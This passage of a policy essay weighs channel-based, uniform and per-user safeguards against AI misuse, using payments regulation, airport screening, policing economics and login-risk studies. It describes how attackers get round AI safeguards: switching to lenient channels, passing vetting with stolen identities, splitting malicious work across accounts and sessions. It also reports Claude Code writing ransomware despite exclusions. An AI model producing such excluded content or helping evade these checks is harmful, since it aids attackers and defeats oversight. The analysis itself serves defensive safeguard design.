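The cut-offs in the two channels are always about 100 times apart. This changes a decision only when the evidence falls between them, so base rates matter most for moderate harms. With this classifier, the two channels treat a flagged request differently only if *L* is between roughly 11 and 1,050 times *B*. Below that range, even a flagged request is worth answering in both channels. When *L* is 1,000,000, both channels refuse on weak evidence, and the base rate only affects whether the developer should answer requests of this kind at all in the riskier channel. When *L* is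 100 million, the base rate doesn't affect that decision either.

A request for an exploit of a patched flaw might well be in the middle range, since the exploit could do serious but limited damage and many honest people need it. Help with a biological weapon is near the top, where a low base rate makes little difference. Toh and Jain don't let a stated purpose lower a model's tier, which makes most sense for harms of this size. A stated purpose is also weak evidence, because a liar can write the same sentence as an honest applicant.

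The three terms also help explain the criteria for differential access. A more capable model has a larger *L*. A mature organisation has a lower *p*, partly because thieves are less likely to get hold of its accounts. A critical organisation has a larger *B*, because refusing it also hurts everyone who depends on it. If refusing a security firm does ten times as much harm as refusing an ordinary user, the cut-off for that firm should be ten times as high.

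The cut-off, or required probability of malice, also depends on whether the developer keeps logs. Suppose stored logs let a developer stop half of the harm that would follow from a bad answer. *L* is then half as large and the cut-off doubles. The developer therefore has a reason to be stricter in channels where it keeps no data, even if the users there are no worse.

Milder safeguards lower *B*. If passing a request to a weaker model is a tenth as bad for an honest user as a refusal and prevents the harm just as well, the second channel's cut-off at *L* = 1,000 falls from about 100 to about 10. The developer should then send flagged requests in that channel to the weaker model instead of refusing them.

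The reasoning so far assumes a flag is equally informative in both channels, but security firms can set off more false alarms. If the second channel is full of such firms and the classifier flags 5% of their honest requests, *R* falls to 19. A developer that changed the base rate in the formula but kept the old *R* would still be too strict with these firms.

### A payments law that uses measured fraud

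Payment companies in the European Union already follow a rule of this type. When a customer pays online, the payment provider must normally apply strong customer authentication. This means at least two proofs of identity from different categories, such as a password the customer knows, a phone they have, or a fingerprint. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, a provider may skip this step for a remote payment that it considers low-risk, as long as its own measured fraud rate is low enough. The limit is stricter for larger payments:

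| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The threshold rule predicts this pattern. An identity check is about as annoying for a €50 payment as for a €500 one, but the possible loss grows with the amount, so the acceptable fraud rate should fall in proportion. The expected fraud on the largest payment allowed would then be the same at each card limit. It is nearly the same at the first two limits, at 13 and 15 cents, but only 5 cents at the €500 limit, where the law is two to three times as strict as proportionality requires.

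To use the exemption, the provider must have a low fraud rate and score each payment in real time. It can't exempt a payment if it finds a warning sign such as malware, unusual spending or an abnormal location. The provider's fraud rate corresponds to *p*, and the evidence about the payment corresponds to *R*.

The regulation makes it difficult for a provider to make its fraud rate look lower than it is. The provider calculates the rate over a rolling 90 days by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type, including those it authenticated. It must count fraud even if it recovered the money. An auditor must check the method and the figures at least once a year, and the auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that.

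A provider whose rate goes over the limit must report it to its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters over the limit, it must stop using the exemption for that type and size of payment. A provider could therefore lose the exemption for €250 card payments and keep it for €100 ones. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit, but must first send its regulator the evidence.

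The same law has an exemption based on channel. Providers may skip authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems that consumers can't use, if the regulator is satisfied that those systems are at least as secure as the ordinary process.

The results are mixed. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), the low-risk exemption covered about 29% of the remote card payments that providers didn't authenticate in 2024. Fraud on these exempted payments fell from 0.10% to 0.11% of their value in 2022 to 0.08% to 0.09% in 2024, compared with a 2024 rate of 0.033% for all card payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments that could fall under common exemptions.

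That comparison makes the exemption look somewhat worse than it should, because the 0.033% includes payments in shops, where fraud is much rarer. For remote card payments alone, the 2024 rate was 0.091%, so the exempted payments were about average. That is still a little disappointing, since providers had picked these payments as low-risk. But authentication protected many of the remote payments in that average and none of the exempted ones. We can't tell from these totals how much fraud there would have been if providers had authenticated every payment.

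The exemption did worse for e-money, which customers hold electronically, for example in an online wallet. The fraud rate on exempted remote e-money payments was 0.142% in 2024, about seven times the rate for all remote e-money payments. Credit transfers under the corporate exemption did much better, with a fraud rate of around 0.0001%, a tenth of the rate for all credit transfers. The EBA and ECB think fraudsters are less likely to target such payments. This low rate is the best evidence in the payments data for relaxing a safeguard in a business channel, although the exemption requires that channel to have equivalent security of its own.

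The EU is now replacing these rules. On October 29, 2026, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0. Four days later, Berryman (2026) noted in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the European Parliament still had to vote and the regulation was not yet law. The compromise text keeps strong authentication and gives more detail on the exemptions, including the one for low-risk payments (Mondaq, *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). New technical standards, including criteria for exemptions, are due after 12 months (Sartor and Orban, *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, 2026). The fraud limits could therefore change, but the current ones still apply.

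### What has to be true

The case for setting safeguards by channel rests on four premises: misuse rates differ between channels, developers can measure those rates, the rates don't change when safeguards do, and developers know how much harm results from allowing misuse and from blocking legitimate use.

Differences between channels are worth acting on only if they are large. If one channel has twice the base rate of another, its cut-off is only about half as high, and using a single cut-off for both would lose little. The comparison also has to be between requests of the same kind. A business channel might receive far more exploit requests than a consumer app, yet a smaller share of them might be malicious.

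AI misuse is much harder to measure than payment fraud. People notice when money is missing from their account and tell the bank, but a developer may never find out that its model helped someone write malware. If the developer estimates misuse from what its own systems catch, the channels it watches least will look the safest, and it may relax its safeguards there. When *p* is small, the cut-off is almost inversely proportional to it, so if misuse is ten times as common as the developer believes, the cut-off is about ten times too high. Payment data have gaps too. Providers reported 26% of their unauthenticated remote card payments in 2024 as outside the authentication rules altogether, and the EBA and ECB want to know whether they were all classified correctly.

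A base rate measured under one set of safeguards may not hold after they change, since attackers can choose the most lenient channel. EU law addresses this by making payment providers continually recalculate their fraud rates and by withdrawing the exemption when fraud rises. But a provider can keep using the exemption for two quarters after fraud passes the limit. This delay may be tolerable when each exempted payment is worth at most €500, but a single cyberattack can cost far more.

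The losses are the least certain part. *L* depends on whether the attack would work, how much damage it would do, and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. A tenfold error in *L* moves the cut-off as much as a tenfold error in *p*. A payment provider knows the amount at stake in every transaction and is liable for unauthorised payments when it skips authentication, so it has good reason to get the balance right. An AI developer loses money when it turns away an honest customer, while most of the damage from a cyberattack falls on the victims. A developer that counted only its own losses would set the threshold too high and let too much through.

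## The case for one standard in every channel

The threshold rule treats the base rate of misuse as fixed. Supporters of one standard reply that a developer's safeguards partly determine that rate, because attackers pick the channel that suits them. A business channel may show little misuse because its users are honest, or because it is hard to enter and its filters are as strict as the consumer app's, so a criminal would gain nothing by going there. In the second case, attackers could arrive as soon as the developer relaxed the safeguards.

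The security writer Bruce Schneier raised this objection to an airport programme in *An Easy Path for Terrorists* (2004). The US government was testing a Trusted Traveler card for frequent fliers who gave fingerprints and a retinal scan and passed a check against police and intelligence databases. Cardholders still went through the metal detector but skipped the more intensive secondary screening unless something set off an alarm. Schneier asked readers to imagine a plotter with six recruits. All six apply, three get cards, and those three go on the mission, knowing they will face lighter checks.

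Kip Hawley, a former head of the US airport screening agency, came to a similar view. In a passage quoted by Schneier (2012), he wrote that a category of fliers with lighter screening "moves to the top of al Qaeda's training list". The men who bombed the London Underground in 2005 would all have qualified for the cards his agency was developing at the time.

Schneier didn't rule out every two-path system. In *Orlando Trusted Traveler Program*, he wrote that the security of the sorting process must make up for the security lost by sorting. A small model shows how demanding that condition is.

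### How far two channels can differ

Suppose a successful attack is worth *V* to the attacker. Channel i costs c_i to enter, including fees, forged documents and effort, and its safeguards stop a share d_i of attacks. The attacker's expected profit there is

(1 − d_i) × *V* − c_i

Setting the profits in channels A and B equal gives the point at which the attacker is indifferent between them:

d_A − d_B = (c_B − c_A) / *V*

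Suppose A is a consumer app that costs $20 to enter and B is a business channel that costs $2,020. For an attack worth $10,000, the $2,000 difference is 20% of the attack's value, so B can stop up to 20 percentage points fewer attacks than A before the attacker switches to B. If A stops 60% of attacks and B stops 40%, the attacker expects to net $3,980 in either channel. For an attack worth $1,000,000, the allowable gap shrinks to 0.2 percentage points.

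Suppose both channels stop 60% of attacks, and 100 attackers each plan one attack worth $10,000. They all use the app, because the business channel costs $2,000 more and is just as hard to attack. The developer therefore measures a base rate of zero in the business channel and, under the threshold rule, has no reason to refuse anyone there. If it relaxes that channel's safeguards until they stop only 30% of attacks, each attacker can expect to make $4,980 there after costs, so all 100 move and successful attacks rise from 40 to 70.

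Real attackers differ in how much they stand to gain. With the same entry costs, these are the attacks for which the business channel becomes the better choice:

| How many fewer attacks B stops | Attackers who prefer B |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | Those with attacks worth more than $10,000 |
| 5 points | More than $40,000 |
| 1 point | More than $200,000 |
| 0.2 points | More than $1,000,000 |

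The attackers with the most to gain switch channels first. If their attacks also do the most damage, a business channel with relaxed safeguards could keep a low base rate of misuse while the average harm per attack rose. A developer that tracked only the base rate would miss the increase in harm.

Better vetting raises the cost of entry. If the developer rejects half of all malicious applications, as in Schneier's example, an attacker has to apply twice on average. At $2,020 per application, the permissible gap for a $10,000 attack doubles to about 40 points. For a $1,000,000 attack it is still only 0.4 points.

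### Attackers who don't compare channels

In this model, attackers know how good each channel's safeguards are, care only about expected profit, can wait, and pay to enter once per attack. Those assumptions fit some attackers much better than others.

Relaxing safeguards in one channel might attract no attackers at first, because attackers who don't know the detection rates can't respond when they change. But they may eventually learn where safeguards are weaker by sending test requests from several accounts and comparing the results, or by reading the conditions the AI companies publish for getting reduced safeguards.

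A slow channel is less useful to an attacker in a hurry. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks, which may be too long for someone who wants to exploit a flaw before most people install the patch. But some applicants to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes reported approval within a business day, according to *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* by the technology consultancy WWT.

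Opportunists use whatever account they already have. A bank employee with a grudge already has access to the business channel through work, while a bored teenager with a chat app has no practical way into it. If most malicious users are opportunists, the base rate of malicious users in each channel will stay roughly the same when safeguards change, and the case for setting safeguards by channel still holds.

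Repeat attackers make the permissible gap smaller than the model's estimate. If an attacker keeps using an account until the developer catches them, and only then pays to enter again, the gap for $10,000 attacks falls from 20 points to about 10, because the attacker spreads the cost of entry over several attempts. But being caught in a business channel might expose the attacker's real name to the police. That risk would help deter attackers from using the channel and widen the gap again.

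### What happens when police profile

Economists have studied the similar problem of how police should divide their searches between two groups that offend at different rates. Police catch more offenders for the same effort if they search the higher-offending group more often. But this doesn't necessarily minimise crime, because people change their behaviour in response to the searches.

Persico (2002), in *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, modelled citizens in two groups who choose whether to commit crimes based on what they could earn legally and how likely the police are to search them. He defined fair policing as searching both groups with the same intensity, and he derived exact conditions under which making the police fairer reduces total crime. These conditions depend on how legal earnings are distributed in each group, which determines how many people would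 change their decision if the chance of being searched changed slightly. If the group that the police search less has more of these people, moving searches towards it can prevent more crime there than it allows in the other group.

This argument supports equal treatment only in some cases. In the abstract of his working paper *Racial Fairness and Effectiveness of Policing*, Persico says only that fairness "sometimes" helps. Knowles, Persico and Todd likewise found in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* that colour-blind policing might intercept more drugs "in some circumstances".

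The law professor Bernard Harcourt (2006) argued more strongly against profiling. His *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* examined proposals to single out young Muslim men for searches in the New York subway. When police move searches from one group to another, the group searched more has more reason to obey the law, and the group searched less has less reason to. If the group searched more responds less to the change than the other group does, total offending can rise. In one of his illustrations, the average rate rises from 1.15 to 1.3 offences per 100 million people. In another example, US tax authorities targeted car dealers and drywall contractors for audits in the mid-1990s, and accountants and bankers might then have cheated more because they could expect fewer audits.

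The same thing could happen with an AI developer's reviewers. In a hypothetical example, a developer splits its reviewers equally between a consumer app with 100 attacks a month and a business channel with 60, then moves half of the business reviewers to the app. Attacks on the app fall by 5% to 95, but attacks through the business channel rise by 20% to 72. The total rises from 160 to 167, even if no attacker changes channels.

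Harcourt admits that nobody knows how the groups' responses to punishment compare. In *Minority Report* (2011), he calls it "a reasonable and conservative guess" that a group with a higher offending rate responds less. His guess could easily be wrong for AI channels. Many people who misuse a free app may be casual users who give up after one warning, while someone who went to the trouble of getting a business account may be more determined. If so, monitoring the app more closely would reduce misuse overall.

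The sizes of the groups matter too. Shalizi points out in *Harcourt contra divinationem* that a majority has more people who can respond when police neglect it. Harcourt's watched group is a minority, but a consumer app probably has far more users than the business channel, so his result is less likely for these channels.

Critics have also questioned the argument itself. Moskos, reviewing Harcourt's book *Against Prediction*, thought it relied too much on offenders behaving rationally and found the claim that profiling increases crime intriguing "more as theory than as practice". *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) goes further, arguing that profiling is always efficient if police implement it properly. This has some merit because police who can tell two groups apart can still choose to search them equally. But the most efficient policy might be to watch the group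 that responds most to policing, even if another group offends more.

Harcourt's result also assumes a fixed amount of policing. That assumption fits human reviewers, but a developer can make a classifier stricter in its consumer app without making it more lenient elsewhere. Business users then face the same risk of detection as before, and the remaining worry is that attackers will switch channels.

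A developer that accepts all of this might still not want equal treatment at every moment. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010) that intermittent periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy, and they found support for their theory in Belgian police data on traffic. Schneier also preferred a mixture of random and profile-based screening at airports. He objected to guaranteeing anyone an easy path. A developer could relax its filters for business accounts and still pick some accounts at random for a full review.

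### A common minimum for the worst harms

"One standard" can mean identical treatment, with the same refusal thresholds, monitoring and friction in every channel. It can also mean a common minimum, where every channel's safeguards must meet a set level for certain harms but can differ in other ways. The attacker-choice model supports only the common minimum. Under that model, safeguards can differ very little between channels when an attack is worth millions of dollars, but quite a lot when it is worth a few thousand.

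Severity is another argument for a minimum. Under the threshold rule, a developer should refuse on very weak evidence in every channel when a mistake would be catastrophic. It would also struggle to show that any channel deserved an exemption. Suppose helping one attacker is 100 million times as bad as refusing one honest user, so the developer should refuse when the chance of malice is above about 1 in 100 million. It reviews 10 million requests of this kind from its business channel and finds nothing malicious. It can then be 95% confident only that the rate of malicious requests is below about 3 in 10 million, which is 30 times the threshold. To show that the rate is below the threshold, it would need around 300 million requests with no malicious ones among them, and a review process that never missed an attack.

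Some proposals combine different levels of access with a common limit. Toh and Jain propose access tiers and a "Capability Boundary" above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access arrangement. WWT describes a lower-level version of this limit in AI companies' cybersecurity programmes, which still block ransomware and mass data theft for everyone.

A written limit works as a minimum only if safeguards enforce it. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described joining Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in April, a few days after applying. The approval still excluded tasks such as writing ransomware, but Claude Code wrote some anyway. Helton also thought the identity checking "wasn't exactly robust". This was an early version of the programme, before Anthropic introduced its tiers.

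A common minimum might help even if attackers change their plans in response. Citing the terrorism researchers Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, Harcourt raises the possibility that blocking the most destructive methods pushes attackers towards less harmful ones. Someone who can't get help with a biological weapon through any channel may try something else, and most alternatives would kill fewer people.

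Some exceptions can be justified even when the potential harm is severe. Anthropic exempts a few vetted life-science partners from its biology safeguards, which is much easier to defend than exempting everyone on a business plan.

A common standard can also be too strict. In June 2026, security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, urged the Trump administration to reverse its restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the group, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same problem. This objection is strong for ordinary exploit work, which many defenders need to do, but much weaker for weapons capable of mass killing, where strict limits would affect few legitimate users.

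### Pressure from large customers

A developer that can make exceptions has a financial reason to make them for its biggest customers. Meta's "cross-check" programme on Facebook and Instagram suggests how this can go wrong. It gave selected users extra human review before Meta removed their posts. Meta had a sensible reason for the programme. The company made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million daily mistakes.

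But the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that the company had chosen the protected users largely according to its business interests. Posts that Meta had already identified as breaking its rules stayed up while it reconsidered them, and decisions took more than five days on average. Meta couldn't show the Board that it tracked whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate.

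Meta's treatment of advertisers was harder to defend. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* (Pulitzer Prizes) reproduces Reuters reporting on internal Meta documents from 2024 and 2025. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had received at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. Fortune (2025) reported that when staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta wanted assurance that its growth teams wouldn't object "given the revenue impact".

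Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Under the threshold rule, that cutoff makes sense only if losing an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. This comparison is a little unfair to Meta, which charged higher prices to suspected advertisers it was less certain about. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" and that the company fought fraud aggressively.

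The evidence about AI companies is much thinner. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) noted that Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. A CNBC report carried in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major enterprise customers when deciding who could use their most powerful models. This doesn't establish favouritism, because many of these companies maintain software that the rest of the world depends on.

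Identical treatment would prevent a large customer from getting a special deal, but the customer could still press the developer to relax the standard for everyone. The Oversight Board recommended public criteria for joining Meta's protected lists, published data on how well the programme worked, and no further protection for commercial users who frequently broke the rules. It didn't recommend treating every user identically, but it did say Meta should immediately remove or hide the most severe violations, whoever had posted them, which amounts to a common minimum.

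### Testing and auditing

A single standard is easier for outsiders to check. If a developer used different safeguards for six channels and three levels of approved user, an evaluator could have 18 combinations to test. An attacker would only need to find the weakest one they could access. Testing every combination for the 1,000 hours that Anthropic's bug bounty participants spent on one set of classifiers would take 18,000 hours.

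How much of that work is necessary depends on how the channels differ. If two channels use the same classifier with different refusal thresholds, testers can score one set of requests and calculate the results at both settings. They can't do that when a company has trained a separate model for some customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber, or when a cloud company handles part of the monitoring. This difficulty is a reason to have fewer versions and to publish who gets which, but it doesn't require identical treatment. EU payment providers work under several fraud limits, and auditors still check their figures.

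Using the same safeguards in every channel also creates a risk, because a jailbreak that works in one will probably work in the others.

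## The case for judging the user instead of the channel

A rule for a whole channel, whether strict or lenient, treats a bank's exploit tester and its disgruntled payroll clerk the same, because both use the same business plan. Supporters of judging the user would check each person instead.

OpenAI leans toward judging the user in cybersecurity. In April 2026, it said it wanted to validate users and their purposes with clear, objective criteria and to automate more of the process over time. It didn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* adds the practical reason that security requests are often ambiguous, so restrictions on them have made work harder for people acting in good faith.

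Anthropic has relied more on human judgement. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company manually vetted customers who needed an exemption from its classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company considered whether each organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well the organisation protected its information.

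Automation is more consistent and can handle far more applicants. But the things software can check most easily, such as a passport or a company registration, are weak evidence of what someone intends to do.

### When the request isn't enough

In some fields, a classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish good uses from bad ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two researchers who used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The same work could help someone make a paralysing agent. Anthropic's biology classifier allowed most of their requests by design, because the company had built it to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, not for the biology.

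Anthropic doesn't claim that these researchers meant any harm, and even an honest statement of purpose might not have ruled out a harmful use. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of people, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic concludes that developers need "account and institutional signals" to judge whether a user is legitimate, and stored data to detect misuse. It thinks the most advanced biology capabilities are safe to offer only through trusted access. These conclusions also support the data retention rule Anthropic had introduced three months earlier, but the toxin cases illustrate the problem well.

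Knowing which institution is involved can help show whether a request needs investigation. In May 2026, the classifier blocked a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The application proposed looking for mutations that would enhance the virus and engineering them into it. It read like civilian research, but the work would take place at a military research institute, which helped persuade Anthropic to investigate further.

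Judging users by their institution still means judging them as a group, though. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A developer that refused everyone at those institutions would make the same mistake as one that judged people by their channel.

### How much a passed check is worth

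Passing an identity check is evidence about a user, just as a flag is evidence about a request. Suppose 90% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones pass. Honest applicants are then 18 times as likely to pass, so a pass divides the odds that an applicant is malicious by 18. If stolen or borrowed identities let 45% of malicious applicants pass, a pass only halves those odds.

The table applies both versions of the check to 100,000 applicants, 100 of whom are malicious.

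| | 5% of malicious applicants pass | 45% pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants who pass | 89,910 | 89,910 |
| Malicious applicants who pass | 5 | 45 |
| Chance that someone who passes is malicious | 1 in 17,983 | 1 in 1,999 |
| Honest applicants who fail | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Malicious applicants who fail | 95 | 55 |
| Chance that someone who fails is malicious | About 1 in 106 | About 1 in 183 |

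The developer may not know which column describes its situation, because an impostor who passes looks like an honest customer. In either case, failing is weak evidence of dishonesty, since more than 99% of those who fail are honest. It therefore makes sense to leave them with the standard safeguards instead of banning them.

Suppose the classifier from the earlier examples, whose flag multiplies the odds of malice by 95, flags a request from someone who passed the identity check. The odds that this user is malicious are then about 1 to 189 with the better check and 1 to 21 with the leaky one. If helping an attacker is as bad as refusing 100 honest users, the developer should answer if it used the better check and refuse if it used the leaky one. If helping an attacker is as bad as refusing 1,000, the developer should refuse in both cases, so even a good identity check doesn't justify ignoring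 every flag.

Adding checks helps less when some malicious applicants can pass all of them. Three independent checks of the better kind would cut the odds that an applicant who passes is malicious by a factor of 5,832. If 1% of malicious applicants control a hijacked account that passes every check, the three checks would cut those odds by a factor of only about 72, and further checks would barely help.

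### Extra proof when a login looks unusual

Websites have a similar problem when someone enters the correct password, because that person may have stolen it. Many large services use risk-based authentication, which compares each login with the account's history and asks for extra proof, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, only when the login looks unusual.

One widely used scoring method works much like the threshold rule. For each feature of a login, such as the network or browser, it divides the feature's frequency among all users by its frequency in this user's history. If 2% of all logins come from a certain network but only 0.1% of this user's do, a login from that network multiplies the risk score by 20. The system multiplies the ratios together, then adjusts for how often the user logs in and how likely attackers are to target the account. If the score passes a threshold, the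 system requires proof of identity.

Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested this method on a year of data from the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, covering 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts. The main signals were the network address and the browser and device details. They replayed the honest logins and simulated attackers who already had the password. Some attackers logged in from anywhere in the world, some from the victim's country, and "targeted" ones also imitated the victim's likely location and device. These are the median results for users with 12 earlier logins:

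| Share of attacks blocked | Attacker from anywhere | Attacker in the same country | Targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | One challenge per 2 logins | Per 1.7 | Per 1.5 |
| 99.5% | Per 4 | Per 3 | Per 2.4 |
| 99% | Per 6 | Per 4 | Per 4 |
| 98% | Per 12 | Per 6 | Per 6 |
| 90% | None | Per 12 | Per 12 |

Telenor's security team had also identified 87 real account takeovers. The system caught 68 of them (78%) while challenging honest users in about one of every six logins. To catch four more, it had to challenge honest users in more than half of their logins.

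The average user had logged in only about four times, and people with little history were challenged more often. With the system set to block 99% of targeted attackers, daily users faced a challenge every fourth login, while those who logged in weekly or less often faced one almost every time. An AI developer would also have little history on new customers. It would have to rely on its starting assumptions about them, and its first requests for extra proof would go mostly to honest people.

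An earlier study had more encouraging results on a much smaller site. In *What's in Score for Website Users*, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021) followed 780 medical students on an e-learning website for nearly two years and recorded 247 features of their browsers, devices and networks. When they used the same scoring method to block 99.5% of targeted attackers, the typical student with 12 earlier logins faced a challenge every sixth login. They also found that, in a simpler model, a tiny change to the threshold reduced the share of attackers blocked from 98% to 75%.

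Those two studies measured how often a system would ask for proof. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined whether attackers could provide it, using more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts at Google. Google's system stopped over 99.99% of attempts by bots and over 92% of those by phishers, who trick people into revealing their passwords. Questions about personal details stopped as few as 10% of phishing attacks, while a prompt on the owner's phone stopped 99% of phishing attacks and 90% of targeted attacks.

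The study also covered 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users. The challenges kept 52% of them from signing in at first, but 97% got into their accounts within a short time.

A challenge gives a developer a third option besides answering and refusing. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) makes this choice by weighing fraud losses, wrongly rejected customers, friction and privacy. A simpler version, without privacy, follows from the threshold rule. Let *C* be the cost of a challenge to an honest user and *s* the share of malicious users it stops. The developer should issue a challenge when the odds of malice are between

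*C* / (*sL*) and (*B* − *C*) / ((1 − *s*)*L*)

The developer should answer below that range and refuse above it. If *B* = 1, *L* = 1,000, *C* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.9, the range runs from 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 105. The developer should now ask for more proof, instead of refusing, when the flagged request comes from the user who passed the better identity check (1 to 189). It should still refuse if the user passed the leaky check (1 to 21). This assumes the challenge would stop 90% of the impostors who had already fooled the identity check, which is optimistic unless the challenge tests something different.

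AI developers can use challenges in a similar way. If someone starts asking for exploits from an account that has been used to write payroll software for a year, the developer could ask for a new login with a security key, or for evidence that the user is authorized to test the target. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for government ID in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

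But a login system only has to check whether the user is the account's usual owner. An attacker who opens an account and asks for exploits from the first day has a consistent history. Attackers can also split their requests between accounts. Anthropic found an Iranian attacker using free accounts across 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less reliable when the attacker broke the work into smaller tasks across several sessions.

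### What banks check

Banks have to ask whether a customer is who they claim to be and whether that customer is likely to commit a crime. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that US banks must have procedures that let them form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity. They also do due diligence by finding out who will use the service and why, and then watch for activity that doesn't fit. Higher-risk customers get more scrutiny.

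BlueDot Impact describes two main ways to apply these "know your customer" checks to AI. AI companies could check their users, or cloud companies could check the developers who rent their computers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed the second.

Helton compares Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to the bank rules. The programme ties security work to a verified identity, blocks activity that stands out from a baseline, and reviews higher-risk users more closely. The comparison works best for identification, because blocking a request that looks dangerous is different from noticing that it is unusual for a particular customer.

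Banks don't always respond to risk as their rules require. Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up 12 shell companies and tried to open accounts for them at banks around the world. Some companies came from tax havens such as the British Virgin Islands, and others from places with a high risk of corruption, such as Papua New Guinea, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). In a working paper from the same year, Findley and colleagues called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The published results were more mixed. Banks did respond to the risks of a company's country, but only slightly, according to a summary by PoliSciData. An AI company could likewise collect a lot of information about applicants and make little use of it.

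A user's purpose is harder for an AI developer to check than for a bank. A bank can compare what a customer said with the money moving in and out. If a café receives large transfers from shell companies, the bank has reason to doubt what the owner told it. An AI developer can compare a stated purpose with later requests, but an honest security tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. The difference shows only when someone runs the exploit, usually on a computer the developer can't see.

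A developer can still verify some facts related to a user's purpose. It can confirm a tester's employer and credentials, and could ask them to prove they control a website by placing a code on it. This would show that they are currently allowed to test the site, but not how they will later use the exploit.

Approval also becomes less reliable over time, because people change jobs and thieves take over accounts. Suppose 1 in 17,983 users is malicious when approved, as with the better identity check. If 1 in 10,000 approved accounts turns malicious or is taken over by a malicious user each year, the rate after one year is about 1 in 6,400. Most of the malicious accounts would then be ones the original check couldn't have caught. This is why banks keep monitoring customers after opening their accounts, and an AI developer would need to do the same.

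### Users behind an API customer

A customer that an AI company has checked may be an app with thousands of its own users. If 10 of an app's 10,000 users are malicious, suspending the whole app cuts off 999 honest users for every malicious one.

Banks have a similar problem when they process payments for other banks, which is called correspondent banking. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, doesn't require a bank to check its customers' customers. According to FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016), the bank must instead understand the other bank's business, reputation and supervision, and assess its controls against money laundering. The first bank then monitors the payments and asks the other bank about any that look unusual, which can lead to requests for information about particular customers.

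An AI developer could do the same with companies that build products on its model. OpenAI goes further by asking its API customers to attach a code to each user, which lets it follow one person's behaviour without knowing who that person is. Intermediaries can pass such codes along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that sends them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At OpenRouter, another intermediary, all requests without a user identifier share a single account-level identity, according to its *User tracking*.

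A code shows the developer a user's history but not the user's identity or purpose. It doesn't carry over automatically between OpenAI's APIs, so the customer has to send the same one each time. Mistakes can also be hard to correct, because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual code that it has blocked under its general safety checks.

The codes also depend on the customer's honesty. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Any profile of that account would have mixed the behaviour of all these customers.

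FATF warns banks against dropping whole classes of customers instead of managing the risk, because doing so may push payments into less regulated services. An AI developer that refused to serve any intermediaries would be doing the equivalent.

### Why the channel still matters

A developer can judge users only on the evidence it has, which ranges from a full account history in a consumer app to nothing when users download the weights.

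Some signals are practical only in certain channels. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, a customer must tell OpenAI which network addresses its requests will come from. That is reasonable for a company's servers but impractical for someone using a phone app on the train.

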